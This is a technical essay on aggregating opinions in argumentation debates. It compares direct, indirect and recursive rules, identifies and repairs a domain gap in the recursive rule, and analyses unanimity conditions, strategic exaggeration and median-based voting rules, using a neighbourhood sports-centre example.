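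An opinion is ε-coherent if |v(s) − e(s)| < ε for every statement s. The tolerance ε must lie between 0 and 1. The upper limit ensures that an opinion is never ε-coherent if it values a statement at 1 when the estimate for that statement is zero or negative.

Agent 2 is coherent at any tolerance above 0.5. Agents 1 and 3 are not coherent at any permitted tolerance, because both value less crime at 1 and its only consequence in the debate, higher property values, at −1, which is the largest possible difference. But a tenant who wants safer streets and fears a higher rent could hold this view without contradiction, because less crime is good in itself and the estimate is based only on its consequences. A rule that accepted only coherent opinions would therefore exclude two of the three neighbours, at least one of whom may be reasonable. This is a strong argument for an exhaustive domain in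 this model.

### The three conditions on an infinite domain

Ganzer and colleagues state anonymity and non-dictatorship as for labels, except that an opinion is now a pair of functions (v, w). They regard anonymity as essential, and it still implies non-dictatorship when there are at least two agents. A rule has an exhaustive domain if it is defined for all profiles of such pairs, which they want because it makes the rule widely applicable.

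The larger change is in how exhaustive domain can be checked. The debate about clearing leaves had 531,441 profiles of labels, so a computer could check whether a rule returned a result for every one. In the sports-centre debate, a profile for three agents consists of 36 numbers, and there are infinitely many such profiles, so a computer can't test them all. A proof has to show that the formula has a value for every profile, including those at the edges of the permitted ranges. Such profiles will occur in practice because people who completely disagree with a link will rate it at exactly 0.

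A profile also needs a number from every agent for every element, so no value represents abstention, whereas the label *undec* could stand for a missing answer. Ganzer and colleagues ask participants in the 2020 version to rate all statements and links, which is realistic for twelve elements but hardly realistic for a consultation with more than a thousand elements.

Ganzer Ripoll therefore enters a missing answer as 0. For a statement, 0 is the neutral value, which is similar to having no opinion, but for a link it means complete disagreement. Suppose that 100 people rate the link from the centre to its historical surroundings at 0.6, but only ten of them rate the link to new business, all at 1. The averages are 0.6 and 0.1, so the first link counts six times as much as the second, although everyone who rated the second accepts it fully. Averaging only the answers given would avoid this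 and preserve anonymity, but a link that nobody rated would have no average, so the rule would need a further provision to cover every profile.

### Direct, indirect and recursive aggregation

Every rule that Ganzer and colleagues propose gives each link r the average of the agents' ratings, w̄(r) = [w₁(r) + … + wₙ(r)]/n. The rules differ only in how they assign values to the statements.

**Direct** aggregation averages what the agents say about the statement itself:

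v_D(s) = [v₁(s) + … + vₙ(s)]/n.

**Indirect** aggregation computes each agent's estimate and averages the estimates:

v_I(s) = [e₁(s) + … + eₙ(s)]/n.

**Recursive** aggregation starts with the statements that have no consequences in the debate and gives each of them its direct average v_D(s). It then works back towards the target, valuing every other statement by the collective values of its consequences:

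v_R(s) = [w̄(r₁)v_R(t₁) + … + w̄(r_k)v_R(t_k)] / [w̄(r₁) + … + w̄(r_k)].

There are also two families of mixed rules, with a parameter α between 0 and 1 that sets the share of direct opinion:

- **α-balanced**: α·v_D(s) + (1 − α)·v_I(s)
- **α-recursive**: α·v_D(s) + (1 − α)·v_R(s)

When α = 1, both families reduce to direct aggregation. Whenever these formulas are defined, their values lie in the permitted range, because they only average numbers in that range.

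The indirect rule goes only one step along the links, whereas the recursive rule follows them to the end of the debate. The recursive rule resembles the label-based rule that puts support before votes, and Ganzer Ripoll acknowledges that the label-based rules inspired it. But when the support for an argument is evenly balanced, the support-first rule uses the votes on that argument, while the recursive rule returns 0 whatever the agents think of the statement.

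### The sports centre under the three rules

| | Direct | Indirect | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the sports centre | −0.03 | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| Loss of historical character | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| More affluent residents | 0.30 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| New business | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Less crime | 1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Higher property values | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The direct results are the plain averages from the table of opinions. The indirect result for the centre is the average of the three estimates, 0.59, −0.26 and −0.11, which is about 0.08. Ganzer and colleagues printed 0.079 in 2020 and 0.076 in 2023, while the neighbours' numbers give 0.077. The result is positive because agent 1's estimate outweighs the two negative ones.

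The recursive calculation starts with historical character and property values, which lead to nothing further. Both have an average of −0.33. Less crime leads only to higher property values, so it gets the same value, and the residents and businesses get theirs from less crime. All the consequences of the centre now have the value −0.33, so the centre does too, whatever the averages of the links. The two starting values are equal by coincidence. The neighbours' own valuations of the centre, the residents, the businesses and crime have no effect because the recursive rule never uses them.

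The mixed rules give values in between. With α = 0.5, the balanced rule gives the centre a value of 0.02 and the α-recursive rule gives it −0.18. The balanced value is positive as long as α is below about 0.70, while the α-recursive value is negative for every α.

Drawing the debate differently would also change the outcome. The centre's effect on historical character counts twice in each estimate, once for each link. Without the link about the listed building, the indirect result for the centre would be 0.25 instead of 0.08. A group can therefore strengthen its case by stating an objection in two versions. None of the three conditions restricts this, since they all concern a rule for one fixed debate.

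### Proofs of anonymity

Let P′ be a profile that reassigns the opinions in P among the agents.

- **Direct.** The sum v₁(s) + … + vₙ(s) contains the same numbers at P′ as at P, in a different order, so v_D(s) is the same. This also holds for the averages of the link ratings, which all the rules share.
- **Indirect.** Each agent's estimate depends only on that agent's opinion. Reassigning the opinions therefore reassigns the estimates and leaves their average unchanged.
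- **Recursive.** As with the label-based rules, the proof works back from the statements without consequences. Their direct averages and all the link averages are the same at both profiles, so every value that the formula computes from them is the same too.
- **Mixed families.** Both parts of the mixture stay the same, and α is fixed, so the result stays the same.

Direct and recursive aggregation satisfy a stronger condition. Their results depend only on the average rating of each element, so agents could exchange single ratings instead of whole opinions without affecting the result. Under the indirect rule, exchanging single ratings can change the result. Suppose two agents value a proposal at −1. The proposal has one consequence, which agent 1 values at 1 and agent 2 at −1. Agent 1 rates the link at 0 and agent 2 rates it at 1. Agent 1's estimate is then their own value for the proposal,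 −1, and agent 2's is also −1, so the indirect result is −1. If the agents exchange only their link ratings, agent 1's estimate becomes 1 while agent 2's remains −1, and the result is 0.

This does not violate anonymity, which concerns reassigning complete opinions, but it does affect how a platform could handle the data. For direct or recursive aggregation, the platform would only have to keep a running total for each element. For the indirect rule, it must keep track of which ratings came from the same person, at least until it has computed that person's estimate.

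### From signs back to majorities

Labels are a special case of these numbers. Write *in* as 1, *undec* as 0 and *out* as −1. The direct average of an argument is then

(number of *in* votes − number of *out* votes)/n,

which is positive if more agents accept the argument than reject it, negative if more reject it, and zero if the numbers are equal. Its sign therefore reproduces the label that the majority rule would give. For the leaf-clearing norm, which two neighbours accepted and one rejected, the average is 1/3. For the complaint that the schedule is too rigid, it is −1/3.

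The translation works because direct aggregation ignores the links. It is harder to apply to the other rules, since accepting an argument is different from welcoming what it describes. Someone who accepts that 6 a.m. is too early has a reason against the norm. But if this acceptance is translated into a valuation of 1, any estimate will treat it as a reason in favour, because the links have no sign. Somebody would first have to rephrase the argument as a consequence, such as getting up before six, which the same person could then value at −1.

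Once agents use the numbers in between, the average's sign can differ from the majority's. If agents 2 and 3 opposed the sports centre at −0.4 instead of −0.5, the average would be about 0.03, and agent 1's strong support would outweigh two mild objections. This is an advantage of numbers if the ratings are comparable and honest, but anonymity guarantees neither. It requires equal treatment of equal ratings, so a cautious person who never goes beyond 0.5 or −0.5 will have less influence than one who always chooses 1 or −1.

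Exaggeration can also decide the outcome. Ganzer and colleagues suggest that a platform could automatically accept a proposal whose collective value reaches a threshold of zero or more. With a threshold of zero, the direct rule rejects the sports centre at −0.03. If agent 1 reports 1 instead of 0.9, the average is exactly zero and the centre is accepted. The other two can respond by reporting −1. If everyone exaggerates this way, the ratings are 1, −1 and −1, and the rule amounts to a majority vote.

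### A gap in the recursive rule's domain

Ganzer and colleagues state that all their rules have an exhaustive domain and call the proof "straightforward". The proof is simple for direct aggregation, because an average of n numbers always exists. The indirect rule divides by the sum of an agent's link ratings. When that sum is zero, the estimate is defined as the agent's own value. The balanced family combines these two rules, so it also has an exhaustive domain.

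The recursive rule also divides by a sum of ratings, w̄(r₁) + … + w̄(r_k), but its definition doesn't cover the case where that sum is zero. This happens exactly when every agent rates every link from the statement at 0, and the rule then divides zero by zero. The published algorithm does the same division without checking for zero. The α-recursive rules have the same gap unless α = 1.

One undefined value can leave much of the debate undefined. Suppose all three neighbours reject the link from less crime to higher property values and leave their other ratings unchanged. The recursive rule then assigns no value to less crime, so it assigns none to the residents or the businesses, and therefore none to the sports centre.

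The paper excludes this by assuming that, "for practical purposes", at least one agent accepts each link to some degree, since otherwise the link would have no influence on the debate. But the definition of exhaustive domain refers to all profiles, with no exception for these. The restriction is also unusual because each agent may reject any link unless all the others reject it too, so it excludes only profiles in which all agents reject the same link.

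The recursive rule also fails the weaker condition that a rule must accept at least all profiles of coherent opinions. If an agent rejects every link in the debate, the estimate for each statement equals the agent's own value, so the opinion is coherent at any tolerance. If everybody holds such an opinion, the recursive rule gives a result only for statements without consequences.

Unanimous rejection of a link is unlikely among thousands of participants, because somebody will probably give even a bad link a rating above zero. It is quite likely in a committee of five. It is also likely on a platform that enters missing answers as 0, because a link that nobody has rated yet looks the same as one that everybody rejects.

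### Falling back on the direct average

We can close the gap by setting v_R(s) = v_D(s) when every agent rejects every link from s, and keeping the original formula otherwise. This is equivalent to deleting links that nobody accepts, as the paper's practical assumption suggests. A statement that loses all its links this way has no consequences left, and the recursive rule already gives such statements their direct average.

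The repaired rule has the properties one would want:

1. It has an exhaustive domain. Either the sum of the ratings is positive and the division works, or the sum is zero and the direct average takes its place. Working back from the statements without consequences, one obtains a value for every statement.
2. It is anonymous. Whether the sum is zero depends only on the averages of the link ratings, and these stay the same when the agents exchange opinions. The direct average stays the same too.
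3. It always returns a coherent opinion. If the sum is positive, v_R(s) is by definition the estimate that follows from the collective values of the consequences. If the sum is zero, the definition sets the estimate equal to the value of s. In both cases v_R(s) − e(s) = 0.

The third step would work with any fallback value, because the estimate matches whatever value the statement has. Coherence therefore does not explain why the direct average is the right choice, and the choice can change the results. In the example where the neighbours all reject the link to property values, the direct average gives less crime a value of 1. The residents and businesses then also get 1, and the centre gets 0.42. If the fallback were 0, those three statements would get 0 and the centre −0.14. The direct average seems preferable because everyone values less crime as highly as possible and denies its only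 listed drawback, so a neutral value would be hard to justify to any of them.

When there are no accepted links, Ganzer Ripoll sets the estimate to 0 instead of the agent's own value. Under that definition, the repair with the direct average is not always coherent. "Less crime" would have a value of 1 and an estimate of 0, a difference that exceeds any permitted tolerance. A fallback of 0 would be coherent there, but it would still ignore the neighbours' unanimous view. This is a reason to prefer the paper's definition, under which a lack of accepted consequences is not evidence that a statement should have a neutral value.

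The repair can make the result jump. Suppose two neighbours rate the link to property values at 0 and the third rates it at 0.01. The average is tiny but positive, and since this is the only link from less crime, its size cancels out. Less crime and the sports centre both get the value −0.33. If the third neighbour now lowers the rating from 0.01 to 0, the value of the centre rises from −0.33 to 0.42, so a change of 0.01 in one rating reverses the decision. The rule remains anonymous, because the same jump would occur whichever neighbour was the last to reject the link.

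A different fallback would remove the jump in this example. Less crime could keep the value of its only consequence, −0.33, even after everyone rejected the link. But then property values would determine what the group thinks of crime, although nobody believes one affects the other.

Suppose a statement is linked to two consequences that have no further links, and every agent values the first at 1 and the second at −1. If a rule averages link ratings and returns the agents' common value for such consequences, no fallback can avoid a jump.

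1. Let every agent rate the link to the first consequence at a small positive number t, and the link to the second at 0. The estimate for the statement is 1, so a coherent result must be within ε of 1.
2. Let every agent rate the links the other way round. The estimate is now −1, and the result must be within ε of −1.
3. As t shrinks towards 0, both profiles approach the profile in which everyone rejects both links. If the rule is continuous, its value there must be at most ε away from both 1 and −1.
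4. These two numbers are 2 apart, and ε is less than 1, so no such value exists.

This argument does not apply to the original recursive rule, because that rule has no result at the profile in step 3. It is continuous wherever it has a result. A rule of this kind therefore cannot combine an exhaustive domain, guaranteed coherence and continuity. Direct aggregation has an exhaustive domain and is continuous everywhere, but it can return incoherent results.

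The indirect rule also jumps, although its domain was exhaustive from the start. If an agent values a proposal at 0.9 and its only consequence at −1, the agent's estimate for the proposal is −1 when they give the link any positive rating and 0.9 when they rate it 0. In a group of three, lowering the rating to 0 changes the collective value by 1.9/3, or about 0.63. In a group of a million the change would be negligible, because each agent's estimate has a weight of one millionth in the average. The recursive rule's jump does not shrink this way, because it occurs when the last supporter of a link gives it up, however large the group is.

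### The timing test

Ganzer and colleagues also tested whether the recursive rule is fast enough for public consultations. They ran it on a desktop computer, using artificial debates with 100 to 200 statements and one to five million opinions, and every run took less than 1.6 seconds. For comparison, they cite a British petition about Brexit that attracted 6.1 million people, though it was in effect a vote on a single proposal. They consider an environmental consultation and a participatory budget more typical, and each of these had on the order of 50,000 votes or participants.

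They tested only the recursive rule because they thought it needed the most computation. This is hard to reconcile with their own theoretical analysis, in which the time for the recursive rule grows with the number of links times the number of opinions, while the bound for the indirect and balanced rules is also multiplied by the number of statements. The test therefore does not establish how long those two rules would take. It also could not have revealed the division by zero, because the link ratings were random numbers between 0 and 1, and there is practically no chance that millions of them would all be exactly 0.

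Collecting participants' opinions is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time. In a debate with 200 statements and an average of only one link from each, every participant would have to supply about 400 numbers.

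## What the three conditions leave open and what an exhaustive domain costs

Direct averaging gave the sports centre a value of −0.03, the indirect rule 0.08 and the recursive rule −0.33. With the repair to the recursive rule, all three rules satisfy the conditions, so the conditions don't determine whether to build the centre, and they also allow rules that no group would want.

### Rules that pass too easily

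A constant rule returns the same opinion at every profile, for example 1 for every statement and every link. It has a result for every profile, and the result never depends on who holds which opinion. It has no dictator, because any agent could hold an opinion that differs from the fixed one. A council that decided to build the centre before it opened the consultation could use such a rule and truthfully claim to meet all three conditions. In the detectives' murder case, three of the 59,049 anonymous rules are constant.

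The three conditions also allow a rule to respond to the agents in the wrong direction. One such rule averages their valuations and then reverses every sign, so if all three neighbours value less crime at 1, the group values it at −1.

The statement-by-statement median is more sensible. For each statement and each link, it sorts the agents' numbers and returns the middle one, or the lower of the two middle ones if the number of agents is even. This number always exists and does not depend on the order of the agents, so the rule has an exhaustive domain and is anonymous. Anonymity rules out a dictator when there are at least two agents. The neighbours value the centre at 0.9, −0.5 and −0.5, so the median is −0.5, a much clearer rejection than the average of −0.03.

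Non-dictatorship on its own excludes even less. A rule could copy agent 1's valuation of the target, the centre, and average the agents' valuations of every other element. The centre then gets 0.9, the same as agent 1's valuation, but new business gets 0.67, where agent 1's valuation is 1. Agent 1 is therefore not a dictator, because a dictator's opinion must match the collective opinion on every element. Yet if the group builds whatever gets a value of zero or more, agent 1 alone decides whether the centre is built.

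Anonymity excludes this rule, because the value of the centre would change from 0.9 to −0.5 if agents 1 and 2 swapped opinions. One could also strengthen non-dictatorship by requiring, for each statement separately, that no agent's value is always the result. But a rule that gave agent 1 a weight of 0.99 on the target would still satisfy this stronger condition.

### Equal treatment of unequal numbers

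Suppose three agents value a proposal at 1, −0.2 and −0.2. The average is 0.2, although two of the three agents oppose the proposal, and the median is −0.2. Both rules are anonymous, and both reverse the sign of their result if every agent reverses the sign of their valuation. In May's setting, where a vote can only be 1, 0 or −1, anonymity and two further conditions single out majority rule. When valuations can also fall between these numbers, anonymity leaves open what the group should treat equally. The average gives every unit of valuation the same weight, while the sign of the median depends only on how many agents are on each side.

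*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) defends majority rule for two-candidate elections. It argues that any other system must give some of a candidate's supporters more weight than others, and that voters who understand this will give whatever response has the most effect. This inequality is compatible with anonymity, because anyone who reported 1 would have the same influence as agent 1.

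### The incentive to exaggerate

Suppose an agent would like the collective value of a statement to be t, and the other n − 1 agents' reports average m. If the agent reports x, the direct average is [x + (n − 1)m]/n, which equals t when

x = t + (n − 1)(t − m).

If this number lies outside the scale, the best report is the nearer end, −1 or 1. So an honest report is best only when the others' average equals t, or when t is the end of the scale towards which the agent wants to move the result. In a group of 101, an agent who wants a result 0.02 above the others' average does best to report 1, whatever t is.

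Suppose agents with valuations 1, −0.2 and −0.2 each want the collective value to equal their own. If agents 2 and 3 exaggerate by reporting −1 and −0.6, the average falls from 0.2 to −0.2, the median of the true valuations. Nobody can then gain by changing their report alone, because agents 2 and 3 have the result they want and agent 1 cannot report a value above 1.

In any such stable situation, everyone who wants a higher result must already be reporting 1, and everyone who wants a lower one must be reporting −1. With three agents, the result is therefore the median of five numbers: the three values the agents want, plus −1/3 and 1/3, which are the averages when one or two agents report 1 and the rest report −1. In the sports-centre debate, the five numbers are −0.5, −0.5, −1/3, 1/3 and 0.9, so the result is −1/3. Agents 2 and 3 would prefer −0.5 but cannot lower the average that far while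 agent 1 reports 1.

A group could ask its members for honest numbers and take such a median. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered agents who each report a favourite value on a line and like other values less the further they are from it on either side. Moulin showed that every rule that is anonymous and efficient, and under which no agent can gain by misreporting, takes the median of the agents' reports and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than agents. Efficiency means that no other value would be better for someone and worse for nobody. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) states a version with exactly n − 1 fixed ballots for n agents, which replaces efficiency with the weaker requirement that every value be a possible result.

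With three agents and fixed ballots at −1 and 1, the fixed ballots cancel out and leave the plain median. If both fixed ballots are at 0, the group stays neutral unless all three agents are on the same side. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) notes that for an odd number of agents, the plain median is also the Condorcet winner, the value that would beat any other in a majority vote. Moulin's limit on the number of fixed ballots matters because n + 1 fixed ballots at the same point would always outnumber the agents' ballots, making the rule constant. A constant rule is also immune to misreporting, but only because reports have no effect.

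The median resists exaggeration because an agent who wants a lower result already has a number below the median. Changing that number to −1 leaves the median unchanged, and changing it to a number above the median can only raise the result. In an example from *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), people rate an AI system's output, and one evaluator thinks the right rating is 3. By misreporting, this evaluator can lower the average from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6.

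How much this helps in a debate depends on what the agents want. Moulin's result assumes that they want the collective value to be close to the number they would honestly report. In the relational reasoning model, that number measures how desirable a statement is. An agent who values the centre at 0.1 may care only about getting it built. If the threshold for acceptance is 0.3 and the median is 0.1, this agent may get the centre built by reporting 1. With a threshold of zero, the agent has no such incentive to exaggerate, because only the number of agents at or above zero matters.

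Preferences may also have more than one peak. Suppose an agent most wants full support for a proposal, would settle for full rejection, and regards a neutral result as the worst. If the others report −1 and 0, an honest report of 1 makes the median 0, while a report of −1 makes it −1, which the agent prefers. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) discusses a criterion by Arribillaga and Massó that compares rules by the individual preferences that can make misreporting profitable. For an odd group of at least three, the median is in the most manipulable class among the rules of Moulin's type that are anonymous and respect unanimity, because every value can still be the result whatever any one agent reports. This does not contradict Moulin, since preferences with a single peak never make misreporting profitable under any of these rules. But it does mean that calling the median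 the safest choice requires an assumption about what the agents want.

A platform that compares several proposals gives agents another opportunity to vote strategically. Suppose three agents rate proposal A at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, and proposal B at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, respectively. B wins by a median of 0.6 to 0.5. If the first agent, who prefers A, raises their rating of it to 1, A's median becomes 0.9 and A wins. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* finds elections by highest median too vulnerable to strategic voting, although extreme scores influence the median less than any other kind of average.

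A debate also has many statements, and Moulin left open the extension from one dimension to two. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) also covers several dimensions, for agents whose preferences about one number do not depend on the others. But taking the median of each number separately can fail when the numbers constrain each other, as probabilities do because they must sum to 1. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) studies the same difficulty for shares of a budget. Ratings in a debate do not have to add up to a fixed total, but coherence constrains them in a similar way.

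### Three kinds of unanimity

Since the three conditions allow a group to reject what all its members support, Ganzer and colleagues add conditions for cases in which the agents agree:

- Sided unanimity: if every agent gives a statement a positive value, so does the group, and likewise for negative values.
- Weak unanimity: if every agent values a statement at 1, the group gives it a positive value, and if every agent values it at −1, the group gives it a negative one.
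- Endorsed unanimity: if every agent values all the direct consequences of a statement at 1, the group gives the statement a positive value, and if every agent values them all at −1, the group gives it a negative one. This applies only to statements that have consequences.

Sided unanimity implies weak unanimity. Both exclude the constant rule and the average with reversed signs, while the plain average and the median satisfy both. The 2020 preprint also included narrow unanimity, which requires that if all agents give a statement the same value, the group gives it exactly that value. Ganzer and colleagues did not consider this desirable because it leaves too little room for indirect opinion, and they dropped it from the journal version.

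The journal version compares the rules on four kinds of profile. These are the results for arbitrary profiles, where the mixed rules have α strictly between 0 and 1:

| | Direct | Indirect | Recursive | α-balanced | α-recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective coherence | no | no | yes | no | α < ε/2 |
| Exhaustive domain | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Anonymity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
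| Sided unanimity | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Weak unanimity | yes | no | no | α > 1/2 | α > 1/2 |
| Endorsed unanimity | no | yes* | no | α < 1/2* | no |
| Familiar monotonicity | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The entries for exhaustive domain presuppose the repair to the recursive rule. The comparison is the same if all agents agree on the links but can hold incoherent opinions. If every agent's opinion is ε-coherent, these rows matter:

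| | Direct | Indirect | Recursive | α-balanced | α-recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak unanimity | yes | yes | no | yes | α > 1/2 |
| Endorsed unanimity | yes* | yes* | no | yes* | α > 1/(2 − ε)* |
| Collective coherence | no | no | yes | no | α < ε/2 |
| Collective coherence if agents also agree on the links | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The asterisks, which are not in the published comparison, mark results that hold only if every agent accepts at least one link from the statement. Suppose three agents all value new business at 1. Two of them value the sports centre at −1 and deny that it would attract any business, and the third values the centre at 1 and accepts the link. If this is the only link from the centre, all three opinions are coherent, because an agent who accepts no link has an estimate equal to their own value. The direct rule, the indirect rule and every balanced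 mixture of the two then give the centre a value of −1/3, but endorsed unanimity requires a positive value. The published proofs omit the case of agents who accept no link. Endorsed unanimity itself seems to be at fault, since it lets a consequence count in favour of the centre even for people who deny that it is a consequence.

Familiar monotonicity requires that a statement's collective value not fall when agents raise their own values for it and keep their ratings of its links and direct consequences. The recursive rule fails this condition because opinions about more remote consequences may change at the same time. In the label-based version, agents had to keep their labels for everything further down the debate. The recursive rule would satisfy that version, because raising agents' values for the statement alone never lowers its collective value.

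### The conflict between weak and endorsed unanimity

No rule in the comparison for arbitrary profiles satisfies both weak and endorsed unanimity. Ganzer and colleagues leave impossibility results to future work, but one follows directly from their definitions. The proof uses a debate in which statement s has a single consequence, a, and every agent values s at 1 and a at −1.

1. By weak unanimity, the collective value of s is positive.
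2. By endorsed unanimity, it is negative.

So no rule with an exhaustive domain satisfies both conditions in such a debate. The argument does not use anonymity, non-dictatorship or collective coherence, and it works even for a single agent, so giving somebody special powers would not help. A dictatorship satisfies weak unanimity but fails endorsed unanimity, as the direct average does. By contrast, a dictatorship can satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions.

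The profile can be realistic. All three neighbours value less crime at 1, and two of them value its only consequence, higher property values, at −1. If the neighbour who loves history also came to fear higher property values, the two conditions would conflict over less crime.

The conflict does not arise for coherent profiles as long as at least one agent accepts the link. That agent would have an estimate of −1 for s and a value of 1, and no permitted tolerance allows a difference of 2. If every agent rejects the link, all the opinions are coherent and the two conditions still contradict each other. The paper excludes this case with its practical assumption that at least one agent accepts each link.

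The same kind of profile shows why no mixed recursive rule guarantees both collective coherence and weak unanimity on an exhaustive domain. Let everyone again value s at 1 and a at −1, and let everyone rate the link at 1. Since a has no consequences, its collective value is −1. The collective value of s is

α·1 + (1 − α)·(−1) = 2α − 1.

Weak unanimity requires this value to be positive, so α must exceed 1/2. Coherence requires it to be less than ε away from −1, so 2α must be less than ε. Since ε is below 1, α would then have to be below 1/2, which contradicts the first requirement. With a tolerance of 0.5, for example, a coherent mixed rule must assign s a value below −0.5 even though everyone gives it the highest possible value.

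The recursive rule can violate unanimity even when the domain is restricted to coherent opinions. Suppose six statements form a chain, each leading only to the next, and every agent values them at 1, 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6 and −1. Each value is 0.4 away from the next, so every agent is coherent at a tolerance of 0.5. But these small differences add up along the chain, and the recursive rule assigns −1 to all six statements, including the first, which every agent values at 1.

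### Coherent agents, incoherent group

The direct average has the opposite problem. It respects unanimity about each statement but can return an incoherent opinion even if every agent is coherent. Ganzer and colleagues show this with two agents who both value a proposal at −1. Agent 1 values its only consequence at 1 but rejects the link, and agent 2 values the consequence at −1 and fully accepts the link. Each agent's estimate is −1, which matches their value for the proposal. The averages are −1 for the proposal, 0 for the consequence and 0.5 for the link. The group's estimate is therefore 0, which differs from its value for the proposal by 1, more than any permitted tolerance.

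Agent 1 would be incoherent under Ganzer Ripoll's definition, which gives an estimate of 0 here. A larger group can fail in the same way under either definition. Suppose nine agents are neutral about a proposal, value its only consequence at 1 and reject the link, while a tenth values both at 1 and accepts the link. Every agent's value equals their estimate. The group values the proposal at 0.1 and the consequence at 1, a difference of 0.9, which approaches 1 as more agents of the first kind are added.

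Both examples depend on disagreement about the link. If all agents give each link the same positive rating, the group's difference between value and estimate is simply the average of the individual differences:

v_D(s) − e_D(s) = [(v₁(s) − e₁(s)) + … + (vₙ(s) − eₙ(s))]/n.

If each of these lies between −ε and ε, so does their average. The direct average therefore satisfies every condition in the comparison on coherent profiles with agreed links, and Ganzer and colleagues recommend it for such settings. For open debates they prefer the recursive family, because they do not expect people to be coherent. Requiring an exhaustive domain means giving up a rule that is simple and respects both kinds of agreement. Keeping such a rule would mean excluding two of the three neighbours in the sports-centre debate and denying all three a say about the links.

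The median can do worse than the average on coherent profiles:

| | Proposal | Consequence | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Median | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Every agent's value for the proposal equals their estimate. The average leaves a difference of 0.67, while the median leaves a difference of 2, the largest possible. This is the doctrinal paradox again, since two of the three agents welcome the consequence, two think the proposal would bring it about, and two oppose the proposal. The median protects against exaggeration but doesn't prevent this.

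### What the coherence measure rewards

Ganzer and colleagues again rank collective coherence above all other conditions. Yet a constant rule that values every statement at 0 always satisfies this condition, because every estimate is then also 0. The constant rule also has an exhaustive domain and satisfies anonymity and familiar monotonicity. It therefore satisfies four of the seven conditions compared, while the recursive rule satisfies only three.

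Weak unanimity excludes the constant rule, but a slightly modified direct average passes both tests. The modified rule averages the link ratings as usual and multiplies the average valuation of every statement by a positive number c smaller than ε/2.

1. The new rule has an exhaustive domain and is anonymous, because the direct average is, and c is the same at every profile. Non-dictatorship holds as well. Even if all agents valued a statement at 1, the result would be c.
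2. Multiplying by a positive number does not change a sign, so the rule satisfies sided unanimity, and therefore weak unanimity. Nor does it change the direction in which the result moves, so familiar monotonicity still holds.
3. Since an estimate is either a weighted average of valuations or the statement's own value, it also shrinks by the factor c. The difference between value and estimate is c·|v_D(s) − e_D(s)|. Two numbers between −1 and 1 are at most 2 apart, so this is at most 2c, which is less than ε.

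The scaled average thus satisfies six of the seven conditions, failing only endorsed unanimity. No rule in the published comparison satisfies as many. Six is the maximum, because no rule with an exhaustive domain can satisfy both weak and endorsed unanimity.

The improvement is only apparent. With a tolerance of 0.5 and c = 0.2, the group's value for less crime falls from 1 to 0.2, and its value for higher property values moves from −0.33 to −0.07. The difference between them shrinks from 1.33 to 0.27, which is within the tolerance. But the group still welcomes less crime and dislikes its only consequence, and with an acceptance threshold of zero, every decision is the same as under the direct average. Because the tolerance is an absolute distance, a rule can meet it by moving every value closer to zero. An agent can do the same. The first neighbour, who assigns 1 to less crime and −1 to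 higher property values, could pass as coherent on that point by reporting 0.2 and −0.2.

Narrow unanimity rules out the scaled average, because a statement that everyone values at 1 would have to keep that value. But no rule that averages the link ratings can satisfy both narrow unanimity and collective coherence on an exhaustive domain. If everyone values s at 1, values its only consequence at −1, and fully accepts the link between them, narrow unanimity requires the group to adopt both values. They are 2 apart, which is too far apart to be coherent.

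A rule that does not average the links can get around even this. Suppose it gives every statement its direct average but always rates every link at 0. Under the 2023 definition, each estimate then equals the statement's own value, so the collective opinion is coherent at any tolerance. The rule also satisfies narrow unanimity and the three conditions. It ignores the agents' opinions about the links, which none of the conditions in the comparison forbids. One remedy would be to apply unanimity to the links too, so that a link everyone fully accepts must have a positive collective rating.

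Mild results would no longer help if coherence concerned signs instead of distances, for example by requiring that a statement's value and its estimate never have opposite signs. This requirement is closer to how coherence worked for labels, and it would bring back the conflict between coherence and direct unanimity that arose there. In the profile just described, weak unanimity and a positive collective rating for the link would give s a positive value and a negative estimate.

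## Vote counts, approval ballots and rival debate graphs, 2011 to 2026

In the relational model, every agent assigns a number to every statement and link. Online platforms usually collect much less, often just votes for or against the comments a participant happened to read. Several models therefore start from votes on arguments and take the graph as given, while in others each agent submits a whole graph. Anonymity mostly still holds under these changes. The exhaustive domain condition fails more easily, because it depends on which ballots count as possible and whether the graph has cycles.

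### Strength from vote totals

Leite and Martins added votes to Dung's attack graphs in *Social Abstract Argumentation* (2011). Participants can vote for an argument, vote against it or leave it alone. If an argument a has v⁺ votes for it and v⁻ against it, its social support is

τ(a) = v⁺/(v⁺ + v⁻ + ε),

where ε is a small positive number. An argument without votes has support 0. In the simplest version of the model, the strength of a is its support, reduced by the strength of each of its attackers b₁, …, b_k:

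M(a) = τ(a) · (1 − M(b₁)) · … · (1 − M(b_k)).

Suppose ten people vote 8 to 2 in favour of the sports centre, 5 to 5 on the objection that it is too noisy and 2 to 8 on the objection that it is too expensive, with votes in favour listed first. With ε = 0.1, the three arguments have support 0.792, 0.495 and 0.198. If nothing attacks the objections, the argument for the centre has strength 0.792 × 0.505 × 0.802, or about 0.32.

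The formula uses only totals, so the rule is anonymous, and agents could even exchange single votes without affecting the result.

Non-dictatorship must be reworded here because a ballot consists of votes and the result consists of strengths, so no ballot can equal the result. A natural substitute is that no agent's ballot alone determines the result. With two or more agents, anonymity implies this unless the rule is constant. Suppose the result were always g(Oᵢ), where Oᵢ is agent i's ballot and g is some function. If i casts ballot a and another agent casts ballot b, the result is g(a), and if they swap ballots, it is g(b). Anonymity requires these to be equal, and since a and b could be any ballots, the rule is constant.

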